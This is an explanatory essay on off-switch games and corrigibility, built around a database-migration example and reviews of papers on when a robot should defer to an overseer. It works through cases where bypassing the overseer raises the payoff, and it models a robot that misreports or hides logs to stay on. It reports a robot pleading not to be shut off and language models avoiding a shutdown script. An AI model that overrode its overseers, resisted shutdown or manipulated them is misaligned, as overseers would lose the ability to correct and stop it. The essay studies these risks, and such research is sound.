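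This result also holds for stopping costs. Suppose finishing the database move is again worth +2 or −2, and stopping costs 0, 1 or 5 with equal probability. A robot that can tell these costs apart waits for the overseer when the cost is 0 or 1 and finishes without her when it is 5, for a payoff of 2.5. Now suppose the robot can tell only whether stopping has any cost. Across costs of 1 and 5, D averages +1 for an unwanted move, so the robot finishes without the overseer whenever the cost is above 0. Its payoff falls to about 2.33 because it now bypasses her when the cost is 1, where she would have decided correctly.

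Garber and colleagues explain these results through the set of states in which the action goes through. The players' observations limit which sets they can bring about, and an optimal pair brings about the best one available. New information can make a better set available, but reaching it may require the robot to wait more often or less often. Their examples prove that such reversals are possible but do not show how often they occur in practice.

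### When another robot affects the value of stopping

The value of stopping one robot can also depend on what another robot does. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies two robots that can each act, wait or switch off. If both are off, the payoff is 0. If the first is off and the second acts, the payoff is u₂, the value of the second robot's action. If both act, the payoff is f(u₁, u₂), a function of the values the two actions have separately.

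When the second robot acts, stopping the first is therefore worth u₂ instead of 0, so the first robot's D is f(u₁, u₂) − u₂. Agrawal and colleagues call this the first robot's "marginal contribution". They prove that the first robot defers in this situation exactly when it would defer in the one-robot game with the same D. If f(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂, then D is u₁ and the second robot doesn't affect whether the first defers.

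If acting together earns a bonus of c on top of the sum, D becomes u₁ + c. The bonus works like a stopping cost because it is lost if the overseer stops one robot while the other carries on. In the paper's example, a robot expects u₁ to be 0.4, with a standard deviation of 1, and its overseer chooses noisily with β = 1. The robot then defers only if its expected D is between −0.5 and 0.5. It would defer without the bonus, but a bonus of 0.15 raises its expected D to 0.55, so it acts without asking.

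In this model, the robot bypasses the overseer because her choices are noisy. She sees all the true values, including what stopping is worth, so private information is not the cause. If she were perfectly rational, waiting would never be worse than the alternatives, whatever the other robot did.

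## Whether the robot can tell the overseer what stopping costs

In the database example, the robot finishes without asking mid-write because the overseer can't see how far it has got. An obvious remedy is to let the robot tell her. Suppose it sends one of two messages, "safe point" or "mid-write", before it waits, and the message is always true. She then knows the net value of continuing, D, in every case:

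| Finishing is worth | Message | D | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | "Safe point" | +2 | Let it finish |
| +2 | "Mid-write" | +5 | Let it finish |
| −2 | "Safe point" | −2 | Stop it |
| −2 | "Mid-write" | +1 | Let it finish |

With the message, the robot can wait every time, for a payoff of (2 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2. Without it, always waiting gave a payoff of 1.75, and the robot could reach 2 only by bypassing the overseer mid-write. The best possible payoff here is still 2, but the message lets the players reach it with the off switch working in every state.

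In the File Deletion Game, the best payoff also rises, from 7/4 to 2, if the assistant can tell the user which type of code it has, because she can then refuse both harmful combinations.

### When the robot can report everything it sees

Garber and colleagues add a single round of messages to their game. After each player makes an observation, both send one message at the same time, chosen from a fixed list. The robot then acts, waits or switches itself off. Sending a message doesn't directly change the payoff, and the message doesn't have to be true. Economists call such messages "cheap talk".

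Corollary 5.6 in the full version of the paper shows that if the robot has at least as many messages as possible observations, there is an optimal policy pair in which it always waits. The robot loses nothing by reporting its observation and leaving the decision to the overseer, because once she knows its observation as well as her own, she can work out what any other pair of policies would have done and do it herself.

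The corollary doesn't rule out other optimal pairs. In the database example, the overseer lets the robot finish whenever it reports "mid-write", so finishing without asking would have the same result. If asking caused any loss, such as the time she takes to answer, bypassing her would be better.

Conversely, if the overseer can report everything she observes, there is an optimal pair in which the robot never waits. For example, she could tell the database robot whether the company still wants the move, and the robot could then finish or switch itself off accordingly, again for a payoff of 2. If both players can report everything, always waiting and never waiting are equally good, so the payoff alone gives no reason to keep the overseer in charge.

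The robot may need fewer messages than it has observations. In the earlier example where stopping costs 0, 1 or 5, the overseer should stop an unwanted move unless the cost is 5, so two messages, "below 2" and "above 2", are enough. With these messages, always waiting gives the best possible payoff, 2.5.

Two messages that only distinguish "no cost" from "some cost" work less well. When the overseer hears "some cost", she has to average over costs of 1 and 5, so she lets an unwanted move finish even when the cost is only 1. Always waiting is then worth about 2.33, and the robot does better by finishing without asking when the cost is 5. A short report is most useful if it divides the costs at the point where her decision should change.

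### When the robot has too few messages

Garber and colleagues show in Proposition 5.7 that an additional message can make the robot defer less. In their example, the robot observes A1, A2 or A3, with probabilities p, p and 1 − 2p. The overseer observes B1, B2, B3 or B4, all equally likely, and stopping is always worth 0. The table gives the value of continuing multiplied by the probability of the robot's observation. To find the expected payoff, we add up the cells in which the action goes through and divide by 4.

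| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| B2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| B3 | −10 | −10 | 1 |
| B4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A robot with only one message can't signal anything by sending it. The best policies are then as follows:

| Messages | What the robot does | Probability of waiting | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always waits | 1 | 30/4 |
| 2 | Waits at A1 and A2, with a different message for each, and acts at A3 | 2p | 39/4 |
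| 3 | Always waits and reports what it sees | 1 | 41/4 |

With one message, the overseer can safely approve only at B4. With two, the robot can tell her whether it has seen A1 or A2, so she can also approve at B1 after A1 and at B2 after A2. This adds 10 to the total. The robot has no message left for A3, where mistakes do little harm, so it acts there without asking and loses 1 at both B1 and B2. The probability p can be as small as we like. If it is 0.01, the second message reduces the robot's waiting from 100 per cent of the time to 2 per cent.

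(The printed payoffs leave a tie that the proof overlooks. With two messages, the robot could also wait every time, using one message for both A1 and A3, and the payoff would again be 39/4. Changing the two entries of −1 to −0.75 breaks the tie. Acting at A3 then gives 39.5/4 and always waiting gives 39.25/4, while always waiting is still best with one message or three.)

The example works because the robot's observation has opposite implications for different overseers. A1 makes the action good at B1 and bad at B2, and A2 does the reverse. A stopping cost can't have opposite implications if it adds the same amount to D whatever the overseer wants. With three possible costs, we can show that if always waiting is optimal without messages, it is still optimal with two messages.

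The three possible costs are low, middle and high, and a loss is a shortfall from the payoff of perfect decisions. If the overseer can't tell any of the costs apart, her loss is at least the sum of the loss from confusing low with middle and the loss from confusing middle with high. If always waiting is still as good as finishing unasked at the high cost and waiting at the other two, then confusing middle with high loses no more than finishing unasked at the high cost does. In that case, a robot with two messages can use one for the low cost and the other for middle and high, and it still has no reason to bypass her. A similar argument shows that it has no reason to switch itself off.

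Messages from the overseer can also make the robot wait more often and bypass her more often. In Garber and colleagues' example for Proposition 5.8, the robot waits 20 per cent of the time and otherwise switches itself off. If the overseer can send it one of two messages, it waits 40 per cent of the time and acts without asking another 20 per cent, and the payoff rises from 1 to 1.3.

### Waiting as a message

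Even without a list of messages, a robot can convey something by waiting. For example, when stopping mid-write meant a loss of 6, waiting only at safe points raised the payoff from 3 to 3.5.

To send this signal, the robot has to finish without asking the overseer whenever it is mid-write, because otherwise she would learn nothing from its waiting. With an explicit message, the robot can get the same payoff of 3.5 without bypassing her.

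Garber and colleagues' name for an overseer who infers nothing from the robot's waiting is "A-unaware" (A is their letter for the assistant). She ignores explicit messages too, so giving the robot a way to report doesn't help her:

| Overseer | Mid-write cost 3, robot always waits | Mid-write cost 3, robot's best policy | Mid-write cost 6, robot always waits | Mid-write cost 6, robot's best policy |
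|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the robot's report | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Ignores it | 1.75 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

When the stopping cost is 3, the robot makes up for the overseer's inattention by finishing without asking her when it is mid-write. When the cost is 6, it can't, because her mistake is to let unwanted moves finish at safe points, and the robot doesn't know which moves are unwanted. At a safe point, finishing and switching off are both worth 0 on average, so the robot can't do better by deciding for itself.

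An overseer of this kind also helps to separate two possible reasons for a robot to bypass her. It might bypass her in some cases so that she can learn something from its waiting in others, or simply because she would make the wrong decision. Garber and colleagues found that their examples of a better-informed human and a less-informed robot have the same solutions when the human is A-unaware. The robot defers less in those examples even though she learns nothing from its waiting, so signalling can't be the only reason it bypasses her.

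### When the overseer can rely on a report

The result for full reports assumes that the players share a payoff, that the report is still accurate when the overseer decides, and that she believes it. Shared payoffs give her a good reason to believe it. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, when a sender and a receiver have common interests, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own policy.

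But shared payoffs don't guarantee that the players will reach this equilibrium. If the overseer ignores all messages, the robot gains nothing by choosing them carefully, and if the robot sends them at random, she is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this outcome "babbling". The players need a way to settle what the messages mean, such as a manual or practice with the system.

Timing can also make a true report misleading. A write may take a fraction of a second, while the overseer may need several seconds to read a message and respond. If the robot keeps working while she reads, its report of being "mid-write" may no longer be true when she decides.

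Suppose the report is still right with probability r when she uses it, whichever message the robot sent. On hearing "mid-write", she expects an unwanted move to have a D of 3r − 2. If r is below two thirds, she should therefore stop unwanted moves whatever the report, and the report has no effect on her decisions. Above two thirds, always waiting is worth

1.75 + (3r − 2)/4

With r = 0.9, this is 1.925. When the robot is mid-write, if it can still get 2 by finishing at once, it does better to bypass her, even though the report is right nine times out of ten. The report restores full deference in this example only if it is always right.

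In Tong's warehouse game, the operator and the robot choose at the same time. She decides whether she is willing to step in, and the robot decides whether to ask. A question can therefore change her willingness only in later rounds, unless they have agreed beforehand what a question means. She puts the probability of a faulty bracket at 30 per cent and would step in if it rose above about 34 per cent. Tong partially analyses repeated rounds, in which earlier questions and visible accidents can move the operator's belief towards that threshold.

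### A robot that wants to stay on

A robot that wanted to stay on for its own reasons would also say that stopping is costly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a game in which a better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The two players' interests may differ. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible observations into parts and in effect reports only which part contains its own observation.

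An invented example shows how this loses information. The overseer doesn't want the database move, so finishing it is worth −5 to her. Stopping costs anything from 0 to 10, with all values equally likely, and only the robot sees the cost. She should stop the robot if the cost is below 5. The robot can't bypass the switch, but it gains an extra b from staying on, which she doesn't share. It therefore prefers to continue, and reports "costly", whenever the cost is above 5 − b.

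| Robot's extra gain b | Reports "costly" if the cost is above | Average cost when it does | Her gain over always stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 6.5 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1 | 5.5 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

When b is 2, the overseer knows some of the reports are misleading, but she still does best to let the robot continue when it reports "costly", because the average cost is then 6.5. Asking for an exact figure wouldn't help. If "8" persuaded her to let the robot continue, the robot would report 8 for every cost above 3. When b is 6, the robot always reports "costly" and she learns nothing.

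According to the MIT notes, if one player loses whatever the other gains, every equilibrium has the same payoffs as babbling. The off-switch game is at the other extreme, since the robot's only goal is to maximize the overseer's utility. A full report restores deference there because this assumption leaves the robot no motive to give a false one.

A robot that could bypass the switch wouldn't need to lie, because it could finish its task anyway. False reports are therefore a particular concern when engineers have secured the switch but the overseer still relies on the robot to tell her when pressing it is safe.

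The overseer could rely less on the robot's motives if she could check its reports. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with "verifiable disclosure", in which agents can withhold information but can't lie. In the database example, the evidence could be a log that the robot can show or hide but can't alter. A robot that wanted to stay on would show the log when it was in the middle of a write and hide it when it could stop safely. An overseer who expected this would take a hidden log as a sign that stopping was safe, so she would learn as much as from an honest report.

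### How people react when a robot objects

People may also respond to an objection that contains no information about what would be lost by stopping. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, tested this with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They analysed data from 85 people, nearly all students. Each had spent about ten minutes with the robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions about their preferences. An experimenter secretly controlled the robot from another room.

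The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants, chosen at random, and kept to the task with the others. The experimenter then announced over loudspeakers that saving the data might take some time and participants could switch the robot off if they liked. In about half the sessions, the robot begged them not to and said it was scared.

Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 (30 per cent) left the robot on, compared with 1 of the other 42 (2 per cent). Whether the robot had been sociable made no significant difference to this choice.

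Participants who did switch the robot off hesitated for an average of 10.00 when it objected and 4.69 when it didn't. The paper doesn't give the unit, but it is presumably seconds. The longest average, 14.36, was among people whose robot had been purely functional until it objected. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the sudden show of emotion conflicted with these people's impression of the robot as a machine. Participants with strongly negative attitudes towards robots hesitated for about as long whether or not the robot objected.

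The 14 people who left the robot on could give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it and six didn't want to act against its will. Others mentioned having a free choice, wanting to see what it would do next, or being afraid of doing something wrong. None of the reasons in the paper was about the data, although the experimenter had just said that the data needed saving.

The objection therefore changed what some people did without giving them any information about what they would lose by switching the robot off. In the off-switch game, an overseer who reacted like this would act as if she would lose more by stopping the robot than she actually would. A database robot that pleaded at safe points could persuade her to let unwanted moves finish, with a loss of 2 each time.

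But 70 per cent of those who heard the objection switched the robot off anyway, though leaving it on had no obvious disadvantage for them. The participants knew they were being filmed, and most were studying for technical degrees, so other people might react differently at home or at work. Horstmann and colleagues didn't test a factual warning, such as a message that switching off now would corrupt a file, so we can't tell from their results whether people would believe such a warning or respond to it more than to a plea.

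## Whether the robot should defer even when it knows better

A robot that can't report to the overseer in time must decide for itself whether to give her the chance to stop it. In the database example, bypassing her mid-write raises the expected payoff from 1.75 to 2. Over a thousand moves, a robot that always defers would leave the company 250 worse off, by the company's own measure.

If someone explained the game to the overseer beforehand, she would probably prefer the rule "finish if you are mid-write, otherwise ask me" to "always ask me", because the robot would override only decisions she would reverse if she could see the write. But this argument assumes that the robot is right about the write and the harm interrupting it would do, and that the payoff includes everything she cares about.

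### If the robot is wrong about the cost

Suppose the robot's "mid-write" reading is false with probability q, and the overseer would stop the move because the company no longer wants it. If the reading is true, finishing is better than stopping by 1. If it is false, the robot is at a safe point and finishing is worse by 2. On average, overriding her gains

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 2 = 1 − 3q

so it pays only if q is below one third, which is also the point above which a report of "mid-write" is no use to her.

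One third sounds like a generous allowance, but q isn't the sensor's error rate. It is the share of "mid-write" readings that are false, which also depends on how often the robot is really mid-write. Take a sensor that never misses a write but mistakes 10 per cent of safe points for one:

| How often the robot is mid-write | Share of "mid-write" readings that are false (q) | Average gain from overriding a stop |
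|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 0.47 | −0.42 |
| 1% | 0.91 | −1.72 |

A robot that mistook the sensor's 10 per cent for q would override her in all three cases. A robot needs a far better sensor when writes are rare than when they are common.

The limit on q also depends on how much is lost by stopping. If interrupting a write causes a loss of k, the robot does better by overriding as long as q is below 1 − 2/k. This limit is two thirds when k is 6 and nine tenths when k is 20. A robot that expects a shutdown to be disastrous will therefore override its overseer on weak evidence, which is reasonable only if its estimate of the disaster is sound.

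Even estimates that are right on average can mislead the robot. Suppose interrupting a write always loses 1.5, so the robot should stop whenever the company doesn't want the move. Its estimates of this loss are 0.5 half the time and 2.5 the other half. If it takes them at face value, it overrides her whenever the estimate is 2.5, expecting to gain 0.5 but losing 0.5. The low estimates don't make up for this, because they only lead the robot to stop when she wants it to.

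The robot can also be wrong about what the overseer values. It then maximises something slightly different from her utility, so the two no longer have exactly common payoffs. Garber and colleagues cite Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) as work that relaxes the assumption that they do.

In the database example, suppose the company keeps good backups, so corrupting the database means a loss of only 1, but the robot still believes the loss is 3. If the robot is mid-write, finishing an unwanted move is then 1 worse than stopping, but the robot thinks it is 1 better. A perfect sensor would not help, because the robot already knows that a write is in progress and is wrong only about how much a corrupted database matters.

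The overseer's use of the switch would not correct the mistake either. In the original game, the robot learns from a press that D is negative. Here the robot already expects her to stop every unwanted move, and it attributes those stops to her not seeing the write. Mistakes about whether the company wants the move are easier to correct, because she knows the answer and a robot that waits benefits from her knowledge.

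### What the payoff may leave out

Garber and colleagues describe a trade-off between maximising payoffs, "potentially myopically", and maintaining the incentive to defer. They don't conclude that robots should bypass their overseers whenever the payoff is higher. Their game lasts one round, so its payoff need not include how bypassing the overseer affects later rounds.

For example, the overseer may value having a switch that works. If each bypass lowers her payoff by v, the payoff from bypassing her whenever the robot is mid-write falls to 2 − v/2, because the robot is mid-write half the time. Always waiting is then better if v is above 0.5. Changing which outcome counts as zero doesn't remove this loss, because it arises when the robot finishes without asking but not when it finishes with her approval.

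She may also have reasons for stopping that the robot's model doesn't include. Suppose attackers have broken into the new server in a fraction e of the cases where she would stop the robot, and finishing the move is then worth −50 instead of −2. In those cases, D mid-write is −47. Overriding her stops gains 1 − 48e on average, so it is better than deferring only if e is below about 2 per cent. A robot whose model doesn't include attackers treats e as zero and overrides her every time.

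A designer who thinks of the attackers can add them to the model, and one who can estimate v can add it to the payoff. The robot would then defer because deferring has the higher expected utility. But a designer can't model reasons to defer that nobody has thought of, and the risk of missing them is the best argument for a rule of deference that doesn't depend on the payoff.

An outside observer also can't easily tell why a machine has carried on. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and continued between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

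An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. In follow-up work at Google DeepMind, telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance. Thorstad therefore thinks unclear instructions are probably part of the explanation. These models had no private knowledge that stopping would cause harm, and shutdown would only have kept them from finishing the remaining problems. But an overseer who saw only that a machine had kept running couldn't tell whether it was behaving like these models or protecting a half-written database.

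### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi proposes a design in which the robot waits even if acting would improve the task payoff. The robot maximises a weighted sum of five separate utilities, which he calls "heads":

| Head | Value |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 if the robot waits, −1 if it acts or switches itself off |
| Access to the switch | 0 minus any change in the probability that the switch works |
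| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the robot tells the overseer is true, −1 otherwise |
| Low impact | 0 minus the average change in a set of other quantities, such as whether the power supply is intact |
| Task | U_a if the action goes through, U_o if it doesn't |

The weights, α₁ to α₅, decrease down the table, and three of the gaps between them have to be large:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B · α₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + B · α₅

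α₄ > 2B · α₅/c

B is the largest magnitude U_a or U_o can take, and c is the magnitude of the smallest non-zero impact penalty. The aim is that no lower-priority gain can make up for a failure to defer.

In the database example, the raw payoffs run from −3 to +2, so B is 3. If c is 0.5, weights of 24, 15, 14, 13 and 1 meet all three conditions. Waiting instead of acting raises the weighted deference head from −24 to +24, a gain of 48. Acting could gain at most 47 elsewhere, with 28 from truthfulness, 13 from low impact and 6 from the task. So the robot waits mid-write, where acting would improve the task payoff by only 0.5 on average.

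Nayebi proves (Theorem 1) that a robot of this kind always waits, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages and keeps its impact to a minimum. Within those limits, it maximises the task payoff. The theorem covers a single round and assumes that the heads are correct and that the robot finds the best policy. It holds regardless of what the two players can see and how often the overseer makes mistakes. Giving the overseer more information therefore can't make this robot wait less, although it could in Garber and colleagues' game.

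If the robot learns the heads from data, the guarantee becomes a limit on how often it fails. With the weights above, the probability of failure is at most about 3.1 times the total error, which is the planning error plus four times the error in the learned utility. A total error of 0.01 allows failures up to 3.1 per cent of the time. Keeping the error that low requires high accuracy, given that the weighted sum can be as large as 69.

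The version for many rounds needs stronger assumptions. The robot might give up deference now for larger payoffs later, so the gaps between the weights must also be wide enough to outweigh all future payoffs. Under Nayebi's conditions, widening the gaps can be enough only if a payoff one round ahead counts for less than a third of the same payoff now. If later payoffs count for more than that, he relies on clipping, which replaces any payoff beyond a limit with the limit itself.

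He also treats clipping and scaling as equivalent ways to keep the task payoffs within bounds. Scaling changes only the unit, but clipping can remove the penalty for stopping. If we clip the database payoffs at −1 and +1, an unwanted database (−2) and a corrupted one (−3) both become −1. The robot would still defer, but it would no longer have a reason to tell the overseer that it was mid-write.

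### Deference without benefit

Nayebi also uses two simple cases to prove that accepting correction and being beneficial overall are logically independent. In the first, continuing is always worth −2 and stopping −1, and a careless overseer approves everything. The robot waits and tells the truth, as it should, but the result is still −2. In the second, continuing is worth a small positive amount and stopping is worth 0. The robot disables the switch and acts, which leaves the overseer better off.

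The first case would still work if we subtracted the value of stopping from both options, because continuing would be worth −1 and stopping 0. The overseer's failure to press the switch causes the loss, and the robot cannot prevent it by deferring.

In the second case, a robot that waited for a rational overseer would have earned the same amount, because she would have approved, so the case doesn't show that deference ever loses anything. The database robot does lose something by always waiting.

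Nayebi adds Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution to guarantee a benefit. The database example doesn't meet the caution condition, because stopping is worth −1.5 on average. Always waiting still gives a raw payoff of 0.25 there, but his result doesn't guarantee it.

### What always waiting gives up

Nayebi's robot can send messages, and the design loses nothing if a true report that it is mid-write reaches the overseer in time. But the low-impact head could discourage that report. Suppose one of the quantities it protects is whether the data is still on the old server. If the robot says nothing, the overseer stops an unwanted move and the data stays where it is, though corrupted. If the robot reports the write, she lets it finish and the data moves. Low impact has a higher weight than the task, so the robot may do best to keep quiet, which it can do without saying anything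 false.

Nayebi's proof assumes that some truthful message always brings the impact penalty to zero. That is doubtful when the robot is partway through writing to a database, because finishing and stopping both leave the database changed. He measures impact against a world left exactly as it was, and a robot in the middle of a task can no longer leave the world that way.

Without a usable report, the loss from always waiting depends on what the overseer knows about stopping costs in general:

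| Cost of interrupting a write | Loss if she knows the average cost | Loss if she thinks stopping is free |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Once the harm from stopping is above 4, an overseer who knows the average lets every move finish, so the loss stops growing. If she thinks stopping is harmless, she keeps pressing the switch, and the loss grows without limit as the harm increases. The builder of a robot that always waits should therefore warn its overseer that stopping can do harm, even if nobody can tell her when.

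Nayebi's weights also protect deference only while the task payoffs stay within B. If an interruption could reduce the task payoff by several hundred and the overseer would still stop half the moves, a robot with the weights above would bypass her. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, avoid this by giving the shutdown instruction "lexical priority" over the task. The robot compares its options by the instruction first and considers the task only to break ties, so no finite task payoff can outweigh the instruction.

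Giving shutdown instructions strict priority makes the rule safer against surprises but more rigid. Once the overseer has told the robot to shut down, it must stop even if stopping mid-write corrupts data, whether that data is worth 3 or 3 million. But the priority applies only once there is an instruction, so a robot that hasn't received one needs another reason to pause and invite it. Nayebi's deference head gives it one by rewarding the pause itself.

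### Deference only in some circumstances

Thorstad instead limits the demand for deference. He asks for agents that shut down on request in specified circumstances C, don't try to prevent such requests in C, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He argues that the definition has to include C because different behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances. In his paper, which concerns arguments about existential risk, he restricts C to cases where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

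An unwanted database move falls far below that threshold, so on this narrow reading a robot that is mid-write may finish without asking. A company could choose a wider C, such as "whenever the robot is at a safe point", which gives exactly the optimal policy pair. In both cases, someone has to judge whether the circumstances hold. If the robot makes that judgement and gets it wrong, it ignores a stop it should have obeyed, and the limits on q and e apply again.

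Thorstad answers that a request to shut down is itself evidence. An agent that hears one should become more confident that continuing could be catastrophic, especially if people can express how strongly they object. In the database example, a second signal would provide this evidence, but an ordinary stop doesn't, because the robot has already allowed for it and D is still +1.

Suppose the robot pauses mid-write and the overseer can answer "stop" or "stop now", with "stop now" kept for emergencies such as the attack on the server. If 2 per cent of her stops are emergencies, overriding every stop gains 0.04 on average compared with always obeying, while overriding only the ordinary ones gains 0.98. The robot has to pause to hear her answer, so this arrangement keeps her involved without requiring the robot to corrupt the data every time the company changes its plans.

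Thorstad adds that an agent that cares about respecting people's preferences will also care whether it has obeyed a request. In the database example, obeying a request to stop mid-write would have to be worth more than 1 in itself to outweigh the better outcome from finishing. Whether it is worth that much depends on the overseer's values and can't be determined from the original payoffs.

Thorstad also warns that designs focused on shutdown can have a high "safety tax", meaning they give up performance for safety. His example is a method that Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested on simulated agents that collect coins. They trained the agents to have no preference between histories of different lengths, so that an agent wouldn't try to prolong its own operation. He points out that such an agent chooses at random between a short game and a longer one, however many more coins the longer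 game offers.

A database robot with these preferences would have no reason to resist being stopped mid-write. But finishing and stopping take different lengths of time, so it would also have no preference between completing the move and leaving the database corrupted. The damage from stopping would therefore not affect its choice between them.

### Deciding when to check

*The Oversight Game* starts from the fact that people can't monitor an agent's every step. At each step, the agent chooses to act on its own or ask, and at the same time the human chooses to trust or oversee it. She can correct the agent or shut it down only if it asks and she oversees. In the main version, both players lose payoff for each unsafe action, each question and each act of oversight.

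The paper proves that if any safe pair of policies exists, one such pair uses the least oversight, and neither player can reduce oversight further alone without making the pair unsafe. It also proves that when the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the human is no worse off. This second result follows immediately if the two share a payoff, and it also holds for some games with different payoffs, provided the human doesn't benefit from the questions themselves.

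Two language models, one playing the agent and the other the human, learned the game on 144 simulated tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On tasks held back from training, the agent asked at 99.4 per cent of risky steps and 3.9 per cent of safe ones. This suggests that agents can learn to ask selectively, although no people took part. In the smart-lock task, stopping early still earned a positive reward, so that task didn't include a harmful interruption.

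This approach doesn't fit the mid-write case well because it assumes both players base their choices on the same fully visible state. An overseer who could see the write would trust the robot to finish, so there would be no conflict. The model therefore helps decide how to use limited attention, but it leaves out the private information that made deference harmful.

Its shared payoff also treats stopping as harmless. Designers list the unsafe actions for each state, but they can't include shutting down. If finishing an unwanted move is listed as unsafe, the robot should ask and let the overseer stop it, even while it is writing data. If finishing isn't listed, asking only lowers the payoff, so the robot should finish. The loss from data corrupted by stopping affects neither choice.

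*The Oversight Game* discusses this problem in its analysis of how well the agent performs its original task. It derives a limit on the loss of performance by assuming that each correction is at most ε worse than letting the agent continue. The paper notes that if the correction is a shutdown, the limit holds only when shutting down is close to the best choice. In the notation used here, this means D can be no larger than ε. Mid-write, D is 1 for an unwanted move and 5 for a wanted one, so a designer who wanted a tight limit would need to let the overseer correct the robot without switching it off.
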